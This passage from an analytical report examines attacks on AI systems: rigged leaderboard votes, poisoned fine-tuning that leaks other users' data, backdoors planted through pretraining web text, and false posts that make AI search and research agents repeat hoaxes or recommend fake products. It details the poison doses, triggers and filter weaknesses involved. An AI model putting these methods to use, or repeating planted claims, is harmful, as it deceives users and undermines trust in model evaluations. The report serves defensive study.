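In a simulation with 20,000 added votes, about 1% of the total, this approach raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the favoured model appeared. It still raised the favoured model by five or six places when that model never appeared. In a more realistic test on a smaller leaderboard of 25 models, where the attacker had to guess which models were answering, the average gain was three to five places.

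Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found two further weaknesses in about 100,000 public votes on 55 models. An attacker can ask only questions that suit the favoured model, for example in a language it handles unusually well, or enter copies of a model that the favoured one usually beats. False votes alone raised models by up to 20 places, and the three methods together by up to 45. These were the largest gains in simulations that let the attacker add up to 10,000 votes. Moving up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000.

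A change of one or two places may not mean much, however, unlike a rise of ten. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes that most affected the ranking on Chatbot Arena. Removing 0.003% of all votes was enough to change the top model, which would be one or two votes in a set of 50,000. Removing votes at random would rarely have this effect, but the result shows that the leading models can be so close that their order is almost arbitrary. An attacker who swaps them affects publicity more than the measurement of their quality.

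All these attacks took place on copies of the data. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to rig the real ranking.

### Contributions that expose other people's data

Some developers also fine-tune models on whole conversations that users contribute. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea tested whether one contributor could make a model reveal what the others had submitted. They mixed 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary questions and answers about mathematics or programming. The poisoned examples looked like normal contributions but made the model more likely to write out questions on a given topic. They then asked the trained model for questions and counted how many of the other contributors' questions it reproduced almost word for word.

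| Model and data | No poisoning | 50 examples | 100 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 2.38% | 8.84% | 8.44% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and programming | 1.90% | 5.85% | 6.07% | 6.86% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, mathematics and programming | 1.21% | 5.97% | 5.53% | 6.69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and programming | 1.19% | 0.84% | 1.28% | 1.47% |

In the first row, 50 poisoned examples raised the number of exposed questions from about 120 to about 445. In the last row, they had no effect. On a third dataset, of short questions about finance and general topics, two of the four models revealed less after poisoning than after ordinary training. The attack was also weaker when the attacker could write only the prompts and a hosted chatbot wrote the replies. With 100 examples, the rate in the first row was 3.49% instead of 8.44%.

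A developer who checked only ordinary quality scores would probably have approved the poisoned models. A measure of how well each model predicted correct answers changed by at most 0.01. Similarity to the wording of the correct answers changed by less than one point out of 100 in most comparisons, but fell by 2.3 to 2.9 points in three of the 16.

Filters didn't help much either. The best one caught 39% of the poisoned examples, but 63% of the examples it flagged were clean. Most of the filters caught nothing. The poisoned examples were good questions and answers, so a language model that judged the quality of each example caught only 4% of them.

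Training the model to predict only the answers, not the questions, reduced word-for-word leaks, and poisoning then had little effect on them. It did less to stop the model from paraphrasing the questions. The exposed questions came from public datasets, but the same attack could reveal a company's private dataset or personal details in users' conversations.

### Making false votes expensive

Most defences against false votes try to raise the attacker's costs. The *Exploring and Mitigating* study, whose researchers worked with Chatbot Arena's developers, adds up the costs like this:

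total cost = number of accounts × cost per account + number of actions × cost per action + cost of recognising the models

Without defences, the attacker needs one account and each action is almost free, so the attack costs about $440, which is the cost of building the software that recognises the models. A rate limit of 100 actions per account would force an attacker who needs 45,000 actions to use 450 accounts. That helps only if accounts are hard to get, so a site also needs account checks, such as a login linked to a phone number. The researchers caution that requiring a login may change how honest visitors use the site.

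Refusing repeated prompts could cost the attacker much less than the researchers estimate. Their figure of $2.20 per action, or $99,000 for 45,000 actions, makes this defence look even more effective, but it assumes that the attacker must build new recognition software for every prompt. Min and colleagues' software recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers to prompts it had never seen. Votes on other models weaken rate limits too, because they let the attacker use nearly every permitted action.

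These are estimates of cost, not records of failed attacks, and they don't cover votes used for training. By the same arithmetic, with a limit of ten ratings per account, the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' main experiment would need 20 accounts instead of one, which is a nuisance but not much of a barrier when accounts are free.

Sites can also look for accounts that vote strangely. *Exploring and Mitigating* compares each account's votes with those of typical users, which exposes an attacker who votes at random whenever the favoured model is absent. An attacker who instead follows the public ranking in those contests looks normal. The site could publish a slightly wrong ranking to catch these attackers, but that would also mislead honest readers. Min and colleagues found that mixing in about 20% normal votes cut the detection rate for one of their attacks to 20% and reduced the attacker's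 gain by less than 15%.

They also tried discarding any vote against a model that past results gave more than a 70% chance of winning. Their attacks still gained six or seven places. Such a filter also harms honest voting. If one model really beats another three times out of four, the filter discards every honest vote for the weaker one, and the stronger model appears to win every time.

Having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers may be a better defense. Rando and Tramèr raise this possibility but didn't test it. It should also hinder the attack that Hillel and colleagues describe, which depends on the same user doing both.

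Expert judgement kept out of the training data is a kind of reference set, and some evidence supports its use. The expert testers were the only check that raised any doubt about GPT-4o before its release. Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-bench, where experts judge answers to carefully written prompts, were notably harder to overturn than those from Chatbot Arena. They think the experts and the prompts are the likely reason, but they didn't test the two separately, so the prompts may explain part of the difference.

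Expert review is slow and expensive, and experts can miss anything they don't think to ask about. A panel that chatted with a poisoned model for a week probably wouldn't mention a wag or type the secret word. The leak that Furukawa and Oprea found is easier to test for, because the developer has the training data and can search the model's answers for copies of it before release.

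## Web pages in language-model training data

A chatbot learns most of what it knows from web text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and user ratings adjust it afterward. Anyone who can put words on a web page is therefore a possible source of training data. Taking a page down later doesn't undo what a model has learned from it, whereas a page that a chatbot fetches while answering affects only that answer.

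### From a web page to a model

A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, might download the code of a travel blog page that contains an article about hiking, readers' comments and a few advertisements. Many language-model developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a new collection of web pages about once a month. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training dataset, and all the documents in two others, FineWeb and DCLM.

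Extraction software then turns the code into plain text and tries to leave out menus and other clutter. Simple rules throw out pages that are, for example, very repetitive or full of symbols. A language detector drops pages in languages the builder doesn't want, and a small model scores the quality of the writing. Builders also remove duplicates.

In pretraining, developers split the remaining text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next token. The result, called a base model, can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on example conversations, a step called instruction tuning, and often then train it on people's preferences.

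### Expired web addresses

For years, most research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could get false examples into a large dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked whether this was realistic in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They looked at image datasets that contain only captions and web addresses, not the images themselves, which would be expensive to store and raise copyright problems. Anyone training on such a dataset downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes years after its makers compiled the list. By then some site owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and whoever buys an expired name can put any image at the old address.

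In 2023, an attacker could have spent about $60 on expired domain names and controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domain names and counted the visitors, sending each an error message instead of an image. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the possible damage, they replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The same method made a safety filter label a chosen picture as indecent more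 than 90% of the time.

They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. Only one matched, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements.

They proposed listing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, next to each address in the dataset, so that the downloading software can reject any image that has changed. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted this, but three large ones published later came without hashes. This may be partly because checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Within months of LAION-400M's release, about 175 million of its images no longer closely matched the originals. A sample of the affected sites turned up nothing malicious, and nobody had seen such an attack, but strict checking would have discarded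 more than 40% of the dataset.

Vandalism on Wikipedia can enter a language model's training data even though editors usually remove it within minutes. Model builders train on complete copies of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule. Each copy permanently keeps any vandalism that was on a page when the copying software reached it. Carlini and colleagues warned Wikipedia that outsiders could predict when the software would reach each page. They recommended copying the pages in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators had time to check them.

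### Two hundred and fifty documents

False text in a dataset matters only if there is enough of it to change the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing time efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text.

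Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase and to leave its behavior unchanged otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the backdoor as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably garbled.

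With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor didn't work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

### Why the count can matter more than the share

About the same number of poisoned documents was enough to poison both the smallest model and the 13-billion-parameter model, although the larger one trained on more than 20 times as much text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, in which case the larger model would have required more than 20 times as many poisoned documents.

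If an attacker controls 0.001% of each model's training tokens, the smallest model sees 120,000 of the attacker's tokens, or about 71 documents of average length, which is fewer than the 100 that failed. The largest sees 2.6 million, or about 1,550 documents, which is six times the 250 that the attacker needs. The same share would therefore probably fail against the small model and succeed against the large one. Larger datasets don't protect a model, and they give an attacker more places to put the 250 documents.

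This is probably because clean documents don't contradict the poisoned ones. In the seal example used to explain the limits for a fixed corrupted share, the genuine photographs counted against the false ones. But an article about hiking provides no evidence about what should follow a phrase that appears only in the poisoned documents. For the same reason, the honest ratings in Hillel and colleagues' study didn't dilute the false financial news. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that does occur.

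The researchers found the same pattern with another backdoor. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but the success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the success rate.

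Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned fine-tuning examples with little effect on their own sometimes created a backdoor when mixed with similar clean examples.

The figure of 250 does not necessarily apply to every kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studied how gibberish and unexpected French in the training text affect a model's performance on clean text. The model's sensitivity depended on its size and how far its training had progressed. The count could also change at larger scales, because Souly and colleagues' largest model, at 13 billion parameters, is probably much smaller than the models behind leading chatbots.

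### What the experiment left untested

Later training on clean text weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained three versions of the model on poisoned data until the backdoor worked almost every time, spreading the poisoned examples differently through the training batches in each version. They then trained all three on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly and by a different amount in each version, but three versions were too few to show which pattern of poisoning lasts longest.

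The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it in a base model, before any fine-tuning. An attacker could use gibberish to make a chatbot useless on some subject, but that is far less dangerous than bad medical advice or sabotaged software. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the instruction tuning and safety training that real chatbots go through. They also didn't test whether 250 documents could teach a complicated behaviour, such as taking a harmful action while working as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools.

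*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addresses both questions with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The researchers gave the model 32 tries at each test. The planted behaviour appeared at least once in 0.2% of tests straight after pretraining, in 22.5% after instruction tuning, and in 24.2% and 20.0% after two further stages of training. A developer who tested only the base model would have seen almost no sign of the poisoning, probably because a base model can't yet work as an agent.

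This is good evidence that a harmful backdoor can survive the later stages of training. It doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to create such a backdoor, because the poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 100 million tokens, which is more than 200 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The figures also come from a single training run.

### How many comments reach the training data?

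Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training data. A real attacker has to put them on the web and hope that they get through crawling, extraction and filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for reader comments, which let strangers add text to pages they don't own. They multiplied the chances of getting through each stage:

chance of inclusion = share of pages with comments × share of comments that survive extraction × share of those that survive filtering

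They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To avoid posting anything on real sites, they replaced existing comments in their copies of the pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. Extraction kept 71.9% of them. The filters used for Dolma 3 then kept 5.5%, which gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

The table follows a million attempts, each on a randomly chosen page.

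| Stage | Share that gets through | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes simple quality rules | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality score | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The false comments had little effect on filtering. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, and most rejections were based on the page as a whole. A false comment on a well-written English page is therefore much more likely than average to pass.

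An inclusion rate of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset would take 250 / 0.0013, or about 190,000 attempts. Most would fail immediately because the page has no comments. A program that skipped such pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

In other ways the estimate is too favourable to the attacker. The 3.4% includes every page with comments, but of 372,883 such pages in a related count, only 84,429 accepted posts from people without an account. If the attacker could use only these, the number of attempts would rise to more than 800,000. Replacing an already published comment also skips the site's spam filter and moderators. The data filters in the estimate come from one open dataset, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones.

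It is also doubtful that 250 comments would be as effective as 250 documents. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. The estimate of 190,000 attempts combines an inclusion rate for short, fluent comments with a threshold for long stretches of gibberish, so it gives only a rough idea of the effort required.

Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on advertisements, which also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, and found that advertising would not work for an attacker. More than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages contained no text advertisements, because an advertisement usually loads only when someone opens the page in a browser.

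### How comments shifted a model's preferences

To see how such comments affect a model trained on them, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on data with known amounts of poison. The poisoned examples favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers took new sentences that favoured one of the names, swapped the names, and recorded which version the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no bias towards either name would score about 50%.

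The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the score, compared with a clean model of the same size. For the models with 0.1% poison, the last column gives the share of the shift that remained after instruction tuning on clean conversations.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, base model | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.1% poison, base model | 0.1%, after tuning | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
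| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

In the largest base model, 0.1% poison raised the score from 52.5% to 71.5%, a clear preference for the attacker's choice. Instruction tuning removed most of this preference, and removed more from the two largest models than from the small ones. The two or three points left at 1.3 billion parameters could be chance, since there were only 20 test sentences for each pair of names. When the poison was plain text without labels such as "Q:" and "A:", no preference remained at that size.

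When 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, the larger base models shifted more than the smaller ones. The larger models also trained on more text, so the number of poisoned tokens may explain the difference. The smallest model trained on about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest on about 520,000. Model size could also explain the difference, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

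These preferences faded during instruction tuning, whereas the agent backdoor appeared only after it, possibly because ordinary conversations can shift a general preference in any direction but don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to ignore it. If so, getting a chatbot to recommend Citroën would be harder for an attacker than planting a backdoor. However, the models are very small, and a probability is weaker evidence than an actual recommendation.

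### Poison Fountain and crawler traps

Some people are already trying to spoil training data. According to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), Poison Fountain launched in January 2026. It supplies website owners with an endless stream of faulty text and code to pass on to AI companies' crawlers. Its makers call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. Crawler traps, which are older, are meant to waste a crawler's time by leading it through an endless maze of generated pages. Any harm to a model is a side effect.

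For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 samples from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and three of the researchers checked 322 by hand. Of the 164 code samples, 109 (66.5%) had at least one defect, such as broken logic or the misuse of a real software library. One program was valid code but had a condition reversed, so it saved an empty value whenever there was something to save. Of the 158 text samples, 110 (69.6%) were defective. One was a fluent baseball report about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

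The researchers then ran the full collection through published filters. The code filter from StarCoder2, a programming model, checks the form of a file but not whether the program works. It kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the hand-checked code that it kept, 65.2% was defective, so it had removed almost none of the defective code.

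StarCoder2's builders took code from public repositories, not web pages, so Poison Fountain's output would reach this filter, and the 93.6% would apply, only if someone uploaded it to a repository. A tool for doing this already exists. The hand check covered only Poison Fountain, and ordinary GitHub code has bugs too, so the 66.5% doesn't show how much worse the poisoned code is.

Text filters gave very different results. The table shows the share of documents that each of three published filtering pipelines kept.

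| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary crawled pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

None of the filters rejected a document because it was wrong. DCLM removed nearly all the false text, but also nearly all the genuine documentation. Most of the Poison Fountain text that failed broke a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which technical writing full of numbers and symbols often breaks too.

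Filters can also let nonsense through. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the pages of one crawler trap and filled them with text that a simple program had generated from word statistics. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of these pages when the paragraphs ended with full stops and 16.4% when they didn't.

Common Crawl's six public collections from January to June 2026 already contain 564 different documents of this kind from three sites that people had mentioned on Reddit. A trap called Nepenthes produced 495 of them, a blogger's home-made trap produced 55, and Poison Fountain produced 14. The researchers separately counted another 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of another trap, Iocaine.

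They also looked for the older Nepenthes pages in FineWeb, the finished training dataset. They searched two of its 2025 crawls, which contain more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. It includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and the language detector classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. Poison Fountain pages couldn't have been there, because the version they searched ends in June 2025.

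Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on any of this output or trace it into a commercial chatbot, so its presence in a dataset doesn't show that it has damaged a model. Fourteen documents are also far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. Poison Fountain writes something new for each visitor instead of repeating a single lesson with a trigger, so its errors are probably scattered, like the careless workers' labels on the tiger photographs. A very large amount of its output might make a model write worse code, but a noticeable effect seems unlikely at the current scale.

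### A small amount of medical misinformation

False medical text can do harm without a trigger, because a patient may ask about the subject at any time. Alber and colleagues tested this in a January 2025 study in Nature Medicine. They used the Pile, a public training dataset, and chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that they had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered data produced more misinformation on the chosen topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

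The researchers then reduced the dose. In their main result, which Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 false articles needed for this cost $5 to generate. TechSpot adds that more than 7% of the model's answers at this dose contained incorrect information, but the poisoning can't account for all of these errors, because an unpoisoned model also makes medical mistakes.

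Standard tests did not reveal the problem, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. A model can pass a broad medical exam and still give dangerous advice about vaccines if few of the questions are about vaccines.

Neither changing the instructions given to the model nor instruction tuning repaired the damage, though instruction tuning mostly removed the car and aircraft preferences. The two studies used different models, data and measures, so it's hard to say why their results differed, but a builder shouldn't count on instruction tuning to undo the effects of bad pretraining data.

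Alber and colleagues also estimated that an attack on Llama 2, whose largest version trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They kept the false articles at 0.001% of the training text, so 20 times as much text requires 20 times as many articles. A few thousand articles might be enough if Souly and colleagues' result applies here, but it may not, because the web contains a lot of accurate writing about vaccines that contradicts the false articles, while nothing contradicted the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

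The researchers' remedy checks the model's answers instead of its training data. Their software picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the claims about them with a knowledge graph, a database of established links such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, reports that the software caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives an F1 score of 85.7%, which together with the 91.9% implies that about one in five flagged answers was harmless. False alarms would make up a larger share of flagged answers in a clinic if harmful answers are rarer there than in the test.

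The check works with any model and runs on ordinary computers, but it depends on the database being correct and up to date. Training data that nobody has tampered with can also be wrong or out of date. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, a curated collection of medical literature, contains treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

### Finding and removing the damage

None of these studies shows that a planted web page has harmed a commercial chatbot, but such harm could go unnoticed because a backdoor stays hidden from anyone who doesn't know the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a programme of several years in which IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, paid teams to find backdoors in finished models. Some teams looked for unusual statistics in the parameters, which is fast but works best on small models. Others used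 the model's behaviour to reconstruct the trigger, which was more successful but needs far more computing. According to the report, traditional detection is infeasible for large language models because they accept so many possible inputs.

Reese and colleagues report that even after a backdoor is found, no method can reliably remove it without harming the model's normal performance, and some of the weakness may remain after an attempted repair. A builder who wants to be certain it is gone may have to clean the data and pretrain again, so it is better to keep the bad text out of the training data in the first place.

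One way to clean poisoned web pages is to have a language model rewrite them before training, which some model builders already do to improve the prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages with different kinds of poison. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of the rewritten documents and a trigger phrase in 6.7%, but a plain claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore protects well against crude backdoors but does little against fluent falsehoods. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtle kind of poison in fine-tuning data that survived all 11 cleaning methods tested.

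Checking whether each document is correct would be a more direct defence, but it's hard to automate. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to look for the defects in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the models' agreement with human checkers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. The human checkers' agreement with each other was 0.92 on a similar scale.

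Filtering pages by their source may be more practical. People had named all three captured sites in public posts, so a builder could have blocked them without judging their pages. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main article, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what strangers have added. They didn't test these measures. Deleting all comments, the strictest option, would also remove useful text, since on many help forums the replies contain the answer.

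## False web posts in AI search answers

An AI search engine can repeat a false page within a day because it fetches outside documents when it answers, without retraining the model. This is called retrieval. False text in pretraining data, by contrast, affects only models trained later.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks an AI search engine whether a café is open on Mondays. A typical system answers in four steps:

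1. It turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine looks for matches in its index, a stored copy of the web, and returns a list of pages. Each comes with a short extract called a snippet.
3. The system selects the passages that best match the question, often by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent what a text means.
4. A language model receives the question and the selected passages together, and writes an answer with links to some of the pages.

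If a stranger has falsely posted that the café closed for good last week, the third step may well select that post because it closely matches the question. The post doesn't change the model's parameters. It is an error in a live input, like a reading from a stuck sensor, so it can affect an answer as soon as the index includes it. Deleting the post ends the effect once the index updates, unless other sites have copied it.

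In February 2026, a journalist showed how quickly a false web post can reach AI search answers. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the journalist's account of spending 20 minutes on a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, Google's AI search results, its Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Despite Schneier's title, the false ranking almost certainly didn't come from training data, because developers don't retrain and release a chatbot overnight. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke. After the journalist added "this is not satire", the chatbots seemed to treat the page more seriously for a while.

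A false post can end up in an AI search answer even if nobody intended harm. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) mentions that Google's AI search once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because it had found an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

### The rabies hoax

The search engine DuckDuckGo has an optional feature called Search Assist, which the company says scans the web, writes a brief answer and links to one or two sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* describes its response in June 2026 to the query "when did trump die of rabies". The response gave Donald Trump's date of death as 7 June 2026, and included a claim that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies too and invented details about the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Trump and Vance were both alive.

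The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit community that makes up absurd news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. The community started in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Another of its made-up headlines was that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. Members wrote dozens of posts about Vance's supposed death, invented a tribute from Trump, and treated the death as real in the comments.

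Search Assist linked to two pages, neither of them on Reddit. One was an article on WKNA49, which looked like the website of a local television station in West Virginia. Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, calls the site a pseudo-site. The article said that Kennedy had advised Trump to let Vance bite him because the bite would give him "superpowers". The other page was a genuine ABC News report about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies, and it didn't mention Trump.

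DuckDuckGo replied that people had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. It fixed the result and said it was planning updates. Tom's Guide confirmed that the false answer no longer appeared. The company's explanation is fair but incomplete, because the trick wasn't subtle. The article was ridiculous, and the second source didn't support the claim. Correcting one answer doesn't show that Search Assist would reject other false pages.

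Most of DuckDuckGo's answer faithfully summarized a false page, so a model could have written it without inventing anything. Tom's Guide nevertheless calls the answer a hallucination, which usually means that a model made something up. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, more plausibly blames both the hoax and the poor way the system combined its sources. Dellinger also lists the outside models that DuckDuckGo uses, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini, but these belong to Duck.ai, its separate chatbot, and don't establish which model wrote the answer.

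The hoax probably did little damage. Hardly anyone would search for the date Trump died of rabies unless they had already heard the joke. None of these reports says how many people saw the answer.

### Many pages, one invention

A page that copies another adds no evidence, so two links under an answer may not be two independent confirmations. The rabies story had a news article, dozens of posts and hundreds of possible witnesses in the comments, but they all came from one joke. They shared a fault, like six thermometers in sunlight. One person can also run several websites as Sybil identities, and no nearby phone can check whether a website is real.

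Repetition also misled people. A Tom's Guide article about the hoax calls WKNA49 "an official news channel". The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, an entry marked as AI-generated in a database of AI incidents, also says that a news channel spread the story. An AI search engine asked about WKNA49 could now find two respectable websites that treat it as a real broadcaster.

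### Thirteen words on a Reddit page

Deep-research agents run many searches for a single question and turn the results into a long report with citations. Zhang and colleagues found that running many searches often doesn't protect the agents from a single false page, because different searches on a topic keep returning the same few pages, and anyone can add text to some of them.

Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling a Comcast subscription, through three open systems: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where users write the content, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. Reddit supplied more than half of these pages. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

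For each system and topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that turned up most often. They added about 13 words to its snippet, recommending a product or business that doesn't exist. In one case, they praised Sol Azteca, an imaginary restaurant near Austin, Texas. Co-STORM's report then included it alongside real restaurants, described it as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

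| System | Reports that received the false text | Reports that cited the page | Reports that named the fake product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% |

The last column matters to a user. It is the chance that the search returns the page multiplied by the chance that the report then repeats the recommendation. For Co-STORM, that is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. The paper's opening summary gives a higher range, 38% to 51%, and describes it as the share of reports that cite the false text. According to the detailed results, it is the share of reports that named the fake product, counting only those that had received the text.

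Co-STORM was easy to influence because it stores every snippet it retrieves. OmniThink keeps only the passages most similar to the subject of each part of its report, which filtered out some of the false text. The topic also mattered, as STORM repeated the false recommendation every time for a fake roadside-assistance service but never for a fake cryptocurrency investment. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more likely to discount claims about unknown cryptocurrencies, but didn't test this.

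The researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added the words there, so none of the attacks took place on a live service. They considered it unethical to post false text on the real web. They could not alter search results for OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research, so they only counted those systems' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations but just three of OpenAI's 748. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* says that 13 words are often enough to manipulate the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search, a broader claim than the experiment tested.

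The 13-word result also depends on the search engine displaying those 13 words. A real snippet shows only about 25 words from a page, and someone who posts a comment can't choose which ones. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second test in which they added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic. The false text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet 18% to 31% of all reports named the fake product. This result is more convincing, and the end of a thread is an unfavourable place for an attacker.

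Other parts of the set-up helped the attacker. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and a newer one might be harder to fool. The researchers chose their target pages from records of the agents' own searches. They also assumed that moderators wouldn't remove the posts, and didn't measure how long one would stay up.

### Companies that post for chatbots

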